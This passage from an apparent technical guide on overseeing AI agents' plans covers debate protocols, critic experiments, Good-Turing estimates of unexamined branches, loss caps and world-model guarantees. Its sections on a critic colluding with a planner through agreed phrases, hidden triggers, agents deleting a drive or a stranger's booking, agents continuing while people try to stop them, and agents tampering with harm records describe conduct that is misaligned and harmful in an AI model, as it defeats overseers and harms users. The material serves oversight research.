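If each safeguard failed with probability 0.09 instead of 0.1, that 67% would fall to 51%. A change of 0.01 in the steps has moved the answer by about 0.15, and no other change has a much larger effect for its size, so K is about 15. Now suppose the whole risk lies in a single event with probability 0.0001. Setting that probability to zero moves the answer from 67% to 0, so K is at least 0.67/0.0001, or about 6,700. (The slope at the true probability is only about 3,700, but K has to cover large changes as well as small ones.)

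In the published protocol, the judge draws 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 samples, which is about 20 million times K².

| Where the risk lies | K | Judge's samples |
|---|---|---|
| Four safeguards, each failing with probability 0.1 | 15 | over 4 billion |
| One event with probability 0.0001 | 6,700 | about 900 trillion |

Plain sampling has a 95% chance of finding a catastrophe within about 30,000 rollouts, so the debate as published needs far more samples in both cases. But its constants come from a proof that leaves wide margins, and a test designed for the hospital's decision would need far fewer samples.

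Suppose the planner claims that each safeguard fails with probability 0.056, which would put the plan exactly at break-even, and the critic challenges the figure for the backup. About 400 tests of the backup are enough to tell 0.056 from 0.1 with a 5% chance of error either way. Plain sampling would need around 60,000 rollouts to tell apart the corresponding catastrophe probabilities, 0.00001 and 0.0001. But if the risk lies in a single event, the judge also has to sample that event about 60,000 times, which saves work only if testing the event takes less work than running the whole plan.

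Debate can therefore beat plain sampling when the risk is spread over several steps that each have a moderate probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a similar condition, that K should be much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. If each run tests four safeguards, the batch has 44,000 steps. The square root of that is about 210, so a K of 15 meets the condition. If each run has a single event, the square root is about 105, and a K of 6,700 is far too large.

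An overseer could also test all four safeguards without a debate, as before. The critic saves more testing in a plan with hundreds of chance nodes, because the judge has to test only the one the critic challenges.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In this protocol, A has to write out the whole computation, which is impractical for a very large plan. Other forms of debate let one side divide a claim into smaller claims and let the opponent choose which to examine. They repeat this until a claim is simple enough for the judge to settle.

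Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report a serious problem with this approach, called the obfuscated arguments problem. In debates between people on physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

Suppose, for example, that a dishonest debater claims a thousand-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

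Barnes and Christiano also describe a general method by which a dishonest debater picks supporting claims that sound reasonable but each have about a 50% chance of being true if the conclusion is wrong. With ten such claims, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand, so the argument almost certainly relies on a false claim, though even the debater may not know which one.

A planner could argue that a plan is safe because each of its thousand branches is safe. A critic that has seen many similar plans fail might be sure that one branch is dangerous without being able to name it. The overseer can't take the critic's word, because a dishonest critic could make the same vague objection to a sound plan. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if checking random parts of it would expose a flaw. Random checks would do this when the argument is short,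 or when many steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false.

### Putting probabilities on the smaller claims

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent does not have to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which a prover divides the claim into smaller ones and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and a human judges the last one.

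Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator can give each claim a one in ten chance of being false. The prover will most likely pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error it exposes, so it gains very little from obfuscation.

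The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. The prover therefore has to divide a claim into a few parts at a time. The main restriction, though, is on the kind of argument that an honest prover can win. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being reversed, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. (An earlier version of the work defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong.)

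A safety argument based on redundancy is very stable. If a plan is safe as long as any one of four protections is sound, the conclusion changes only if all four are unsound, so ρ is 1. But if the plan is safe only when each of 100 branches is harmless, a small doubt about each can add up to a large doubt about the plan, and ρ is 100. Arguments that a catastrophe is very unlikely often have this second form because they have to cover every route to it. The protocol rejects sound arguments that are too unstable. An overseer might accept this for the sake of safety, but would lose some good plans.

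*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The opponent either shows that the argument is more sensitive than the rules allow or picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. In the paper's example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If a debater says that two-thirds of them do when most do not, a random check of those papers has at least a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't support it. If the debater says that exactly 50 do, a single error could reverse the verdict and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it, so the protocol lets the opponent reject the argument as too sensitive.

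This protocol's guarantee holds for each question, while prover-estimator debate's guarantee holds on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also prove that when human judgement is a black box, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρ^d queries, where d is the number of rounds, and that their protocol essentially matches this limit.

For the plan with 100 branches and one round, a random check has at least a 1% chance of hitting a false claim, so about 300 debates give a 95% chance of finding it. That may be practical if the judge can settle each claim by reading. But to keep the total risk below 0.00001, the claim for each branch would have to be that its probability of causing a catastrophe is below one in ten million. Settling one such claim by plain sampling would take about 30 million rollouts without a catastrophe.

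### Experiments with critics

These theorems assume that the debaters can carry out the honest strategy. Experiments have tested how well current models work as critics, but mostly on problems where failure is common.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a model propose answers to 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. A critic could agree or disagree with each answer, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. They compared these judgments with those the weaker model made when only the proposer had defended its answer. They scored the judgments by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

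| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the pairs where the critic helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. These pairs differed from the others in that the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis about why the critic helped, because they had only five pairs. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, so an overseer could skip the rounds of rebuttal. A critic of code can also offer an input that makes the program fail, which is as easy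 to check as a dangerous path through a plan.

Human judges may use debate better than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people became more accurate after hearing a debate, but not after hearing a single expert argue for one answer. Model judges had mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance.

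Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the overseer's task. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, a model predicted the consequences of each proposed action before the agent took it. In one arrangement the agent could ignore the prediction, while in another a predicted violation blocked the action and the agent had to revise it. The table compares the blocking arrangement with no prediction. The digital tasks have a safety score out of 100, and the household figures are the percentages of simulated tasks that agents completed with confirmed safety.

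| Agent | Digital, no prediction | Digital, blocking | Household, no prediction | Household, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

Blocking made all four agents safer on digital tasks, but only one safer on household tasks. It also used about six times as many tokens on digital tasks and three times as many on household tasks. When the predictions were only advice, two of the four agents became less safe on digital tasks.

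The predictors missed many of the risky actions even when their overall accuracy was fairly high, and they did worse at predicting harm several steps ahead. Overall accuracy is especially misleading when danger is rare. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a predictor that labels every action safe is right 99.99% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also found that some of the safety gains remained when they corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, whether or not the warning is accurate.

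A critic can agree with experts on most steps and still miss rare dangers. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), two critics of software-operating agents agreed with human experts on 89% and 91% of 200 randomly chosen steps. A danger that occurs once in 10,000 steps would most likely not appear in a sample that small. If a critic wrongly objected to even 5% of harmless steps, it would also raise about 500 false alarms for each real danger.

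Noticing a failure is also easier than explaining it. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) tested critics on robot actions that people had labelled, including 264 failures. Open models without special training misidentified the type of failure in most cases, and fine-tuning raised one critic's accuracy at identifying the type from 33% to 74%. The hospital's overseer needs the explanation, because without a named path it has nothing specific to check. A critic that flags the right step for the wrong reason may still help it somewhat. The human graders in *Counsel* (2026) categorised such critiques separately from those that should not have flagged anything.

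### A critic that misses what the planner missed

An honest planner removes the dangers it detects, so the ones left in its plans are those it missed. A critic that catches 90% of dangers in a general test might catch far fewer of these if it evaluates plans the way the planner does.

There is good evidence that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. The effect was strongest for models from the same developer or family. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), errors also become more alike as models become more capable. Using a different kind of system may not help much either, since in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all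 the confident errors of an automated judge of another type.

If two critics each miss a danger 20% of the time, they both miss it 4% of the time when their errors are independent, and 20% of the time when their errors always coincide. The overseer can estimate the overlap by giving both critics plans with known dangers. These dangers should include mistakes the planner has made before, because ones the overseer invents may be easier to spot. It may also help to give the critic different information, such as the hospital's incident reports, and to withhold the planner's explanation of why the plan is safe.

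### A critic that cooperates with the planner

A critic might also notice the danger and not report it. This could happen if the critic is a copy of the planner, or if training has rewarded both models whenever the overseer approves a plan. Its silence is then much weaker evidence that the plan is safe. Suppose the overseer thinks a plan is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and an honest critic would find 90% of dangers and never raise a false alarm. Silence from that critic lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 9%. If there is a 20% chance that the critic is protecting the planner, silence lowers it only to 22%.

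A critic's warning is useful whatever the critic's motives, as long as the overseer can test the path to harm it describes. Debate protocols are more vulnerable to dishonest models when used to show that a risk is low, because their guarantees require an honest debater arguing for the true answer. If both models agree to understate a probability, neither will challenge the estimate.

The overseer can make it harder for the planner and critic to cooperate by rewarding the critic for each confirmed danger, and by planting dangers that the critic can't tell from the planner's own. The planted dangers let the overseer catch a critic that stays silent about everything. But the planner could mark its own dangers with an agreed phrase so that the critic can tell them apart, so the overseer should have the plan reworded before the critic reads it. Rewording won't remove a signal in the plan's structure,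 such as the order of its steps.

### A critic that never stops objecting

Rewarding objections creates the opposite problem. A critic can always think of another remote danger, and checking each one uses some of the overseer's 1,000 rollouts. At ten forced rollouts per objection, a hundred objections would use them all. The overseer can reduce the number of objections by asking for a path, a probability and a loss with each one, and by ignoring dangers that are just as likely if the records stay where they are.

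Barnes and Christiano faced a similar problem with debaters who kept returning to the same question, so they made a debater give up a small part of its score to continue. The hospital's overseer could reward the critic according to the expected loss that the tests confirm, and deduct the equivalent of 0.1 units of expected loss for each objection. The critic would then gain nothing by reporting a catastrophe with a probability below one in ten million.

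The critic also needs a reason to state probabilities honestly. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a debater says 99.99%, a judge who picks whichever answer looks better once the truth is known will favour the exaggeration 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the stated probability. Under this rule, a debater who exaggerates scores 0.02 points more than an honest one when the claim is true but 5.3 points less when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

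A fee can also suppress a serious warning if the danger consists of many small parts. If the planner divides the hospital's catastrophe into 1,000 paths by the minute of the last failure, each path has an expected loss of only about 0.1 units. The critic would gain nothing by reporting them one by one, although their combined expected loss is 100 units. The overseer should therefore let the critic group paths that share a cause and charge one fee for the group. If the paths have no common description, the critic can still show that there are many of them by naming catastrophic runs in randomly chosen bins.

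## Approving a plan with unexamined branches

After a search, an estimate and a critic's report, most plans will still have branches that no rollout has entered and nobody has examined. The overseer can't inspect them, but it can estimate how likely a real run is to enter one and limit what the plan may do there.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose an overseer has run 1,000 rollouts and wants to estimate the chance that the next run will enter a branch none of them reached. It can set aside each rollout in turn and check whether any of the other 999 followed the same branch. If 30 rollouts each followed a branch that no other rollout did, the next run has about a 30 in 1,000, or 3%, chance of entering a new branch.

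This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking the German Enigma cipher. To derive it, let pᵢ be the probability of branch i. The branch stays out of all N rollouts with probability (1 − pᵢ)^N, so the expected total probability of the unseen branches is

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^N.

The chance that branch i appears exactly once is N pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Adding this up over all branches and dividing by N gives the expected value of the estimate:

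Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1).

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term, which is close to 1 for a rare branch. On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/N.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, an image-processing program had not crashed, and 447 of the paths through it had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. The chance of finding a new kind of crash was no higher, since such a crash would count as a new path. After another 12 hours, the estimate was below 1 in a million. These estimates describe the inputs that the fuzzer generates, which may differ greatly from what users supply. The hospital's overseer should likewise count only plain rollouts, since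 forced ones would distort the estimate.

### How far off the estimate could be

A single batch may contain unusually few branches that appear once. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, give a bound that holds whatever the branches' probabilities are. If f₁ branches appeared once, then with probability at least 1 − δ the unseen probability is at most

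f₁/N + (1 + √2) √(ln(4/δ)/N).

With 1,000 rollouts and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.16, so the bound is 19%. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take about 255,000 rollouts.

Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, gets a tighter bound by counting how often later rollouts entered a branch that no earlier rollout had entered. If this happened in 20 of the hospital's last 500 rollouts, or 4%, the bound would be twice that rate plus a margin of 1.7 percentage points, or 9.7%.

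Both bounds assume that the overseer fixed the number of rollouts in advance. An overseer who keeps checking and stops when the figure looks low enough will be wrong more often than the stated 5%. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this problem with an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 unit and bets that the unseen probability is below some value u. Each rollout multiplies the gambler's money by

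1 + λ(u − Z),

where Z is 1 if the rollout revealed something new and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. While the unseen probability is u or more, these bets don't make money on average, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. An overseer who sees the gambler reach 20 can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the unseen probability is below u, however often it has checked. The unseen probability can only fall as rollouts accumulate, so the conclusion remains true.

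Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting points. A simpler version for the hospital fixes λ at 0.4, starts betting at the 501st rollout, and gives a bound of about 6.5%.

| Figure used | Chance of an unseen branch | Expected loss if the worst loss is 1,000,000 | Expected loss if the worst loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-Turing estimate | 3% | 30,000 | 30 |
| Betting bound | 6.5% | 65,000 | 65 |
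| Maurer's bound | 9.7% | 97,000 | 97 |
| Bubeck and colleagues' bound | 19% | 190,000 | 190 |

The table shows the losses if every unseen branch ends in the worst possible way. If all 1,000 rollouts ended safely, and the overseer's check would have recognised a catastrophe, the rule of three gives a much lower limit of 0.003 on the probability of catastrophe, or 3,000 units of expected loss. The Good-Turing estimate is still useful because checks can miss harm. The overseer can study each branch that appeared and catch harm that an automatic check missed, but it can't do this for branches that never appeared.

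Li and colleagues tested their method on about 5,000 sessions in which people used coding agents. They sorted the agents' failures into 538 kinds and estimated the chance that the next session would contain a kind not yet seen. That chance was about 15% at the start, and certifying that it had fallen below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions. When an automatic judge labelled most sessions, the method needed only 896 verified labels but 8,943 sessions.

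### What counts as the same branch

The estimate depends on how the overseer groups rollouts into branches. The next table applies four groupings to 1,000 rollouts of the records plan with its four safeguards. The last grouping assumes that if a safeguard fails, it is equally likely to fail in any of the move's 1,000 minutes.

| Rollouts share a branch if they have the same | Average number of branches seen once | Estimated chance of an unseen branch |
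|---|---|---|
| Answer to "did any safeguard fail?" | 0 | 0% |
| Number of failed safeguards | 0.19 | 0.02% |
| Set of failed safeguards | 1.6 | 0.16% |
| Set of failed safeguards and minute of each failure | 323 | 32% |

The plan is equally dangerous in every row. In the first row, the catastrophe shares a branch with hundreds of harmless rollouts in which one safeguard failed, so the overseer would wrongly consider the catastrophe examined. In the last, the overseer would treat a backup that fails at 2:14 as a different danger from one that fails at 2:15. It is sensible to put two rollouts in separate branches if someone who had studied one would still have a reason to study the other.

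Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a similar effect in data from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. When they divided 14 activities into 44 and then 78 states, by sensor tilt and movement intensity, the share of the data in poorly covered states increased. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data was in states with fewer than five examples. They note that merging states can only lower this share, so the share under a coarse grouping is a lower bound on the share under a finer one.

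A planner that chose the grouping could make almost any plan look fully examined. The overseer should therefore settle it before seeing the results.

### Stopping outside the examined branches

The overseer can approve only the branches it has examined and require the plan to stop for a person's input on any other branch. The Good-Turing estimate then predicts how often the plan will stop. If the estimate is 3%, a hospital group moving records at 10,000 sites should expect about 300 stops. If each stop loses 20 units in delay and staff time, the average loss is 0.6 units per run, small compared with the benefit of 10.

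Frequent stops are more disruptive. If a plan has 100 stages, each with an independent 3% chance of entering an unexamined branch and stopping, about 95% of runs will stop at least once. Staff who answer many needless calls may also start approving every request without checking it, so the stops would still cause delays but no longer provide protection.

The number of calls should fall over time, because each answer adds a branch to the examined set. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor when a situation is unlike any it has met. It eventually performs nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even when some errors are irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that the total chance of catastrophe can go to zero, whereas earlier results covered only the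 average. The total matters because if the risk on run t is 1/(t + 1), the average risk falls to zero, but a catastrophe is still certain to happen eventually.

These results depend on the assumption that what an agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones. A hidden trigger violates that assumption. For example, tickets 482916 and 482917 look almost the same, but only one triggers the deletion of the archive.

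The overseer also has to test whether the plan stops for the right reason. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, doesn't count an agent as abstaining if something in its environment prevented it from completing a risky action. A rollout in which the database rejected the delete command is therefore no evidence that the plan would have asked before deleting.

### Harms that stopping cannot prevent

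Stopping a plan does not help if the harm is done before anyone can react. If a script deletes 1,000 records a second and a technician takes five minutes to respond, 300,000 records will be gone. The plan therefore has to pause before a dangerous step and wait for permission.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes incidents in which agents kept acting while people tried to stop them, and others in which the agent had destroyed the means of recovery. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's cache when it deleted the user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Another agent, exploring what it could do in a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place.

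A plan can do irreversible harm without deleting anything, for example by sending patient records to the wrong address. Stopping a plan partway can also cause harm, as with an interrupted restore, so the overseer should examine the stopped state as carefully as any other outcome.

Stopping the plan also depends on noticing the danger. A monitor that only counts records would miss the blank allergy fields, so the plan would continue.

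### Capping the loss and moving the irreversible steps

When stopping might fail, the overseer can limit the harm any branch can do. If a paper archive caps the loss at 1,000 units, the expected loss from unseen branches falls from 30,000 units to 30. The plan could also move one ward at a time, or write only to a copy of the database. The cap has to apply to the whole run, because a thousand steps that can each lose 1,000 units could together lose 1,000,000. Something outside the plan, such as the database's permissions, should enforce the cap.

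Li and colleagues explain that no amount of sampling can replace a cap on losses. Without a cap, an event too rare for any test to detect can still make the expected loss arbitrarily large.

If permissions differ between branches, the overseer can weight each branch by the most it could lose, as in a risk-weighted measure that Pal and colleagues propose. The Good-Turing argument still works, with each branch that appeared once contributing its maximum loss. Suppose 28 of the 30 could lose at most 1,000 units and the other two could lose 1,000,000. The expected loss from unseen branches is then

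(28 × 1,000 + 2 × 1,000,000) / 1,000 = 2,028 units.

This is much lower than 30,000, but nearly all of it comes from two rollouts. Another batch might easily contain none of the more dangerous branches, or five, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The order of the steps matters too. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit every later correction. If the hospital deletes its old archive first and then enters an unexamined branch, stopping will not restore it. If the deletion comes last, most surprises will happen while the archive still exists. Suppose only four of the 30 branches that appeared once became unfamiliar after the deletion. The estimated chance of a surprise after the archive is gone is then 0.4%, compared with 3% if the deletion came first.

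This reordering has limits. Some faults in the new system may appear only when the whole hospital is using it, so the overseer would have to keep the old archive for weeks after the move. That costs money and leaves a second copy of the patients' data to protect.

Combining these measures can make a plan acceptable when no single measure would. Suppose stopping fails to prevent the loss one time in ten. With a possible loss of 1,000,000, the 3% chance of an unseen branch still allows an expected loss of 3,000 units. With a cap of 1,000 and no stopping, it allows 30, three times the benefit. With both, and 20 units for each stop, the expected cost is

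0.03 × (0.1 × 1,000 + 20) = 3.6 units.

Using the betting bound of 6.5% instead raises this to 7.8, which is still below the benefit of 10, but using the 19% bound would raise it to about 23. The overseer must also allow for any risk in the branches it has examined.

If the plan can't stop safely and nobody can limit its losses, the overseer should usually reject it, because 1,000 clean rollouts can't show that the risk is below the break-even point. The exception is when leaving the records in the old system is at least as dangerous.

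### Calculating the risk without sampling

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of catastrophe from a plan's possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. For example, it could model the hospital retrying a failed move the next night, with later nights riskier because the backup is out of date.

| Night | Move succeeds | Try again next night | Records lost |
|---|---|---|---|
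| First | 0.9 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 |
| Any later night | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 |

Let x be the probability of eventually losing the records, starting from the first night, and y the same probability starting from a later one. Each is the chance of losing them that night plus the chance of losing them after another attempt:

y = 0.001 + 0.099y, so y ≈ 0.00111

x = 0.0001 + 0.0999y ≈ 0.00021.

The true risk is about twice the estimate from the first night alone. The calculation covers any number of retries and handles rare branches as easily as common ones. Tools such as PRISM solve much larger systems of such equations and check the result against a requirement, such as a probability of loss below 0.00001. When a person or the planner makes a choice during the plan, the tool can assume they pick the most dangerous option.

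The answer is exact only for the probabilities supplied. If the risk on later nights is really 0.01, x rises to about 0.0012. The number of states can also grow too large to handle, as with other exact calculations on plans.

Few researchers have applied this method to plans by language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no study that used PRISM-style checking on them. The only study it included on probabilistic safety was *ProbGuard* (2025), which models an agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. It uses the chain to predict risk while the agent runs. This adds a delay of less than 50 milliseconds for household agents and about 100 for self-driving cars, so it could warn an overseer before a dangerous step. But a chain learned from recorded runs has the same weakness as plain sampling, because the records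 may contain no example of the rare transition that leads to danger.

### Requiring a bound on harm before each action

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee. This requires a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the hospital, the verifier might have to prove that the probability of losing the records is below 0.00001 before the plan could run.

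The overseer may not know which world model is right, so Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider many theories of the world at once in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Each theory has a prior probability, which the system updates as data arrive. Before an action, the system uses the highest probability of harm that any still-plausible theory predicts.

A theory counts as plausible if its current probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all more likely theories. Suppose the overseer has three theories about the rival plan with nine safeguards.

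| Theory | Current probability | Chance of catastrophe | Included if α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards are independent | 95% | 1 in a billion | 1 |
| A power failure can disable them all | 4% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 |
| The new software can erase both copies | 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |

When α is 0.05, only the first theory counts and the plan passes. At 0.02, the second also counts, the expected loss is about 100 units, and the overseer rejects the plan. At 0.005, all three count and the expected loss is about 10,000 units.

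Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory stays in the plausible set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided α is less than δ times that theory's prior probability. If the true theory had a prior of 10% and the overseer wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.005. To keep the guarantee, the overseer would then have to judge the plan by a theory that is 99% likely to be wrong.

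Their experiment showed the same tension. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. When α was near 0, the safety check rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was near 1, the check rejected few actions and the agent died often. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

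The limit on risk per action also mattered. With a 10% limit, the agent often died even when the check used the true probabilities. Twenty-five actions that each carry a 10% risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

### Where a proven bound can be trusted

A proven bound is only as reliable as the world model behind it. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee requires the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. If none of the hospital's theories includes a power failure, the bound does not cover that risk, however small α is. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a theory in which harm occurs and one in which the system *records* harm make the same predictions until the recording fails. An agent that could tamper with the records might then cause harm that never appears in the data. Other open problems include how to calculate the probabilities for realistic theories and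 how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the risk estimate.

A model that predicts well most of the time may still be unsafe to rely on. In the review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because errors anywhere from observation to execution can lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that people can formally check, and cites work that measures how much accuracy such a model loses by simplifying the world. That measurement would help the overseer allow for known simplifications, but like tests of a simulator, it would be least reliable in rare situations.

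*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends using a cautious world model where feasible, one that allows for more outcomes than can really happen. This is easiest when the claim to be proved is narrow. Proving that the migration tool can't change the original records requires an accurate model of only the database's permissions, whereas proving that no patient will receive the wrong drug would require a model of the whole hospital.
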